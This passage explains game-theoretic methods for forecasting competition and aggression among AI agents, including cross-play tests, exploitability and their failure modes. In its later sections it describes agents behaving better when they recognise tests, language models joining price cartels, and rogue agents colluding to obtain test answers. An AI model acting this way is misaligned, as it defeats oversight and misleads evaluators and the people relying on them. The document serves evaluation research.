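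For larger groups, a Schelling diagram, named after Thomas Schelling, shows when an agent gains by competing. It plots one agent's reward for cooperating and for defecting against the number of others that cooperate. If the line for defection is higher throughout, each agent does better by defecting whatever the others do. Perolat and colleagues found that use of the beam in their orchard followed this pattern late in training.

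Wellman and colleagues' running example, a series of auctions, provides the numbers for such a diagram. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the next item is worth to it, either 30 per cent (low) or 50 per cent (high). The table gives a bidder's average reward for each choice in the simulations with three and five bidders. A third policy, which bids 70 per cent, earns less than either in these cases.

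| What the others bid | Three bidders: bid low | Three bidders: bid high | Five bidders: bid low | Five bidders: bid high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low | 51.5 | 44.2 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| One high, the rest low | 44.7 | 40.9 | 32.0 | 36.3 |

With three bidders, bidding low earns more than bidding high, and the only equilibrium in pure policies is for everyone to bid low. With five, the first bidder to switch to high bids gains 1.6, while each of the other four loses 5.6. A second bidder then gains 4.3 by switching too. A developer who tested three agents would therefore predict low bidding, but adding two more agents would end it.

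A Schelling diagram has to reduce behaviour to two options and treat the other agents as interchangeable, so it would not show that an agent in Perolat and colleagues' orchard competes mostly with its one or two nearest rivals.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together adapt to each other's habits, so their behaviour as a pair may not predict how either will act with an unfamiliar agent. Lanctot and colleagues measured this effect in Laser Tag, a game in which an agent earns a point by hitting another twice with a beam. They trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random starting conditions, and then paired agents from different training runs. The table gives the two agents' combined points per game.

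| Map | Independent learners, same run | Independent learners, different runs | PSRO variant, same run | PSRO variant, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| Middle | 23.1 | 9.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| Largest | 20.2 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |

On the smallest map, independent learners earned 34 per cent less reward against agents they had not trained with than against their training partners. On the largest map, they earned 72 per cent less. Lanctot and colleagues treat this as a loss of skill, but the figures also matter for predicting aggression because every point in this game is a successful attack. On the largest map, agents that had trained together tagged each other three and a half times as often as agents that had not. A test that used only training partners would have greatly overestimated how often agents from different developers would tag each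 other.

Agents trained with a faster variant of PSRO, which exposes them to a mixture of opponents, behaved much more consistently. In a version of Gathering without the beam, even independent learners did almost as well with agents they hadn't trained with as with their training partners, presumably because they could collect apples without responding much to the other agent.

Melting Pot makes such tests systematic. Developers train their agents in one of its environments, then mix some of them with unfamiliar agents whose policies are fixed. The trained agents are the majority in some tests and a small minority in others. The score is their average reward. The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 applied the idea to language-model agents, which had to reach mutually useful outcomes with unfamiliar partners in situations described in ordinary prose.

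An agent can score highly in a test like Melting Pot's by exploiting trusting residents, so a high score doesn't show that it is cooperative. To predict competitive behaviour, testers also need to compare the residents' rewards with those in games where the agent is absent or uses a peaceful policy. The choice of residents also matters. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent may do well with partners that share its objectives but fail against hostile ones, and that many theoretical results assume all agents learn in the same way.

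### Searching for an agent that can exploit the others

A developer who has a set of policies can ask how much any agent would gain by abandoning it. Lanctot and colleagues add up these gains:

sum over all agents of (best reward available against the others' policies − present reward)

In a two-player game, exploitability is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. If both cars in the Chicken example are peaceful, each could raise its reward from 3 to 4 by turning aggressive, so exploitability is 1 + 1 = 2.

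In a mixed-motive game, exploitability measures what an attacker would gain, which may differ a lot from what the victim would lose. In Chicken, the driver who swerves loses 2 when the other gains 1 by driving straight. In the Stag Hunt, exploitability is zero when both hunters go for the stag, but a hostile partner could still desert, and the other hunter would lose 4. Testers should therefore report the victim's loss alongside the attacker's gain, and search separately for attackers that will accept a lower payoff to harm the victim.

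Testers can calculate exactly how exploitable a policy is only in small games. In larger settings, they train an attacker against the policy, which is at least as exploitable as the attacker's results show. If the attacker fails, the policy may be sound or the attacker may have trained badly. Even a patch that defeats one attacker may fail against the next, as happened with the Go program KataGo.

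Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) point out in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* that comparisons between training methods can mislead, because measured exploitability depends on which alternative policies are available. A method that finds few policies can make its own solution look stable. They therefore also tested each solution against a fixed collection of six to nine policies from separate training runs.

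### Where the predictions go wrong

A matrix that lacks some policies can become more misleading as others are added. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four policies. The first three earn 1, 2 and 3, whatever the other player does. The fourth earns 4, 6 and 8 against them, and 4 against itself. If the matrix contains only the first policy, a player could gain 3 by switching to the missing fourth. Adding the second policy changes the predicted outcome and raises that gain to 4, and adding the third raises it to 5. The gain drops to zero only when the fourth policy is added. The predicted reward rises from 1 to 3 as the first three policies are added, which gives no sign that the gain from switching is also growing.

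PSRO would avoid this trap if its training step always found the true best response, because the fourth policy is the best response from the start. In practice, the training step finds an approximation. Even an exact best response may not be the most useful policy to add. Smith and colleagues constructed a game of rock-paper-scissors in which PSRO adds the best response to the current solution and still lacks the policies it needs to reach the equilibrium.

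Random variation between games is a smaller problem than policies missing from the payoff matrix, because researchers can measure the variation by resampling their results, but resampling can't reveal a missing policy. In a simple auction with two bidders, Wellman and colleagues estimated the matrix from only 20 games per combination of policies. A general bound guaranteed only that the average payoffs were within about 5.6 of the true values. By repeatedly resampling the same 20 results, they estimated that a bidder could gain about 0.24 by leaving the predicted equilibrium, and the true figure was 0.01.

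Predictions can still be wrong when the payoff matrix is complete, because games such as the Stag Hunt have more than one equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, a population in which 49 per cent initially hunt hares will eventually hunt only stags, while one that starts at 51 per cent will eventually hunt only hares. Predicting the outcome in such a case requires knowing the agents' initial habits to within two percentage points.

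How agents learn can decide the result as well. The stable share of one half in Chicken assumes that all cars draw on one common pool of policies. If two separate learners always face each other and are aggressive with probabilities x and y, the equations become

dx/dt = x·(1 − x)·(1 − 2y) and dy/dt = y·(1 − y)·(1 − 2x).

If the first learner's probability of aggression, x, rises slightly above one half, the second learner's, y, falls, which makes aggression more rewarding for the first. One ends up always aggressive and the other always gives way, like Reddi and Vinnicombe's hawks and doves. Half of all choices are aggressive whether there is a common pool or two separate learners, but a quarter of encounters end in a clash with a common pool and none do with separate learners. Replicator dynamics has formal links to some standard learning algorithms, but language-model agents that read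 one another's messages may follow neither pattern.

Predictions about language models also become outdated quickly. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of language models played a repeated social dilemma, and each generation could inherit the strategies that had worked for the last. Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, GPT-4 agents started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini agents often stayed below 60 per cent. These 2024 models all played the same game, so nobody could have predicted the differences from the rules alone. The results are also weak evidence about those companies' current models, since even successive Claude models have differed in whether they join price cartels.

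An agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Suppose an agent recognises 80 per cent of tests and never sabotages a rival in those, but does so 10 per cent of the time in the remaining tests and in real use. The tests will show sabotage in 2 per cent of cases, a fifth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in that estimate without correcting the bias. Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse than it would in real use, if it treats a simulated market as a game in which bluffing is part of the rules.

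### Checking predictions against what happened

Empirical game-theoretic analysis has a good record of explaining behaviour after the event. For example, one study offered reasons for the repeated, ruinous price cutting among agents in a 2003 trading tournament. Explaining an outcome is easier than predicting it because researchers already know which policies to put in the payoff matrix. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects the solution of a restricted matrix to the full game, or the simulated game to the real situation, so confidence in the method rests largely on experiments.

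In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single agent has. Their categories have since come closer to a real test. Anderson reviews the incidents of the following eighteen months, including the attack on Hugging Face and the Claude espionage campaign, and concludes that nobody should have been surprised.

This supports using the categories as a list of things to watch for. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because the warning gave no probabilities or dates. Anderson also started from incidents that had already happened, so the review would not include warnings that did not come true. The match is also closer for collusion than for conflict.

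Anderson predicts more specifically that groups of rogue agents will tend to pursue more ambitious goals than the individual agents that form them. He considers the evidence from the Hugging Face attack mixed. The agents sought each other out after getting stuck, as he would expect, but the group pursued only the modest goal of getting the answers to its tests.

Hammond and colleagues recommend studying how well tests and simulations match real deployments. Such a study would need a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. Before releasing a purchasing agent, for example, a developer could publish the share of negotiations in which it expects the agent to make a false claim, with a range, and a separate figure for negotiations against copies of itself. After three months, an outside auditor could check a random sample of the records. The developer would have to leave the model unchanged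 until then, or make a new forecast with each update.
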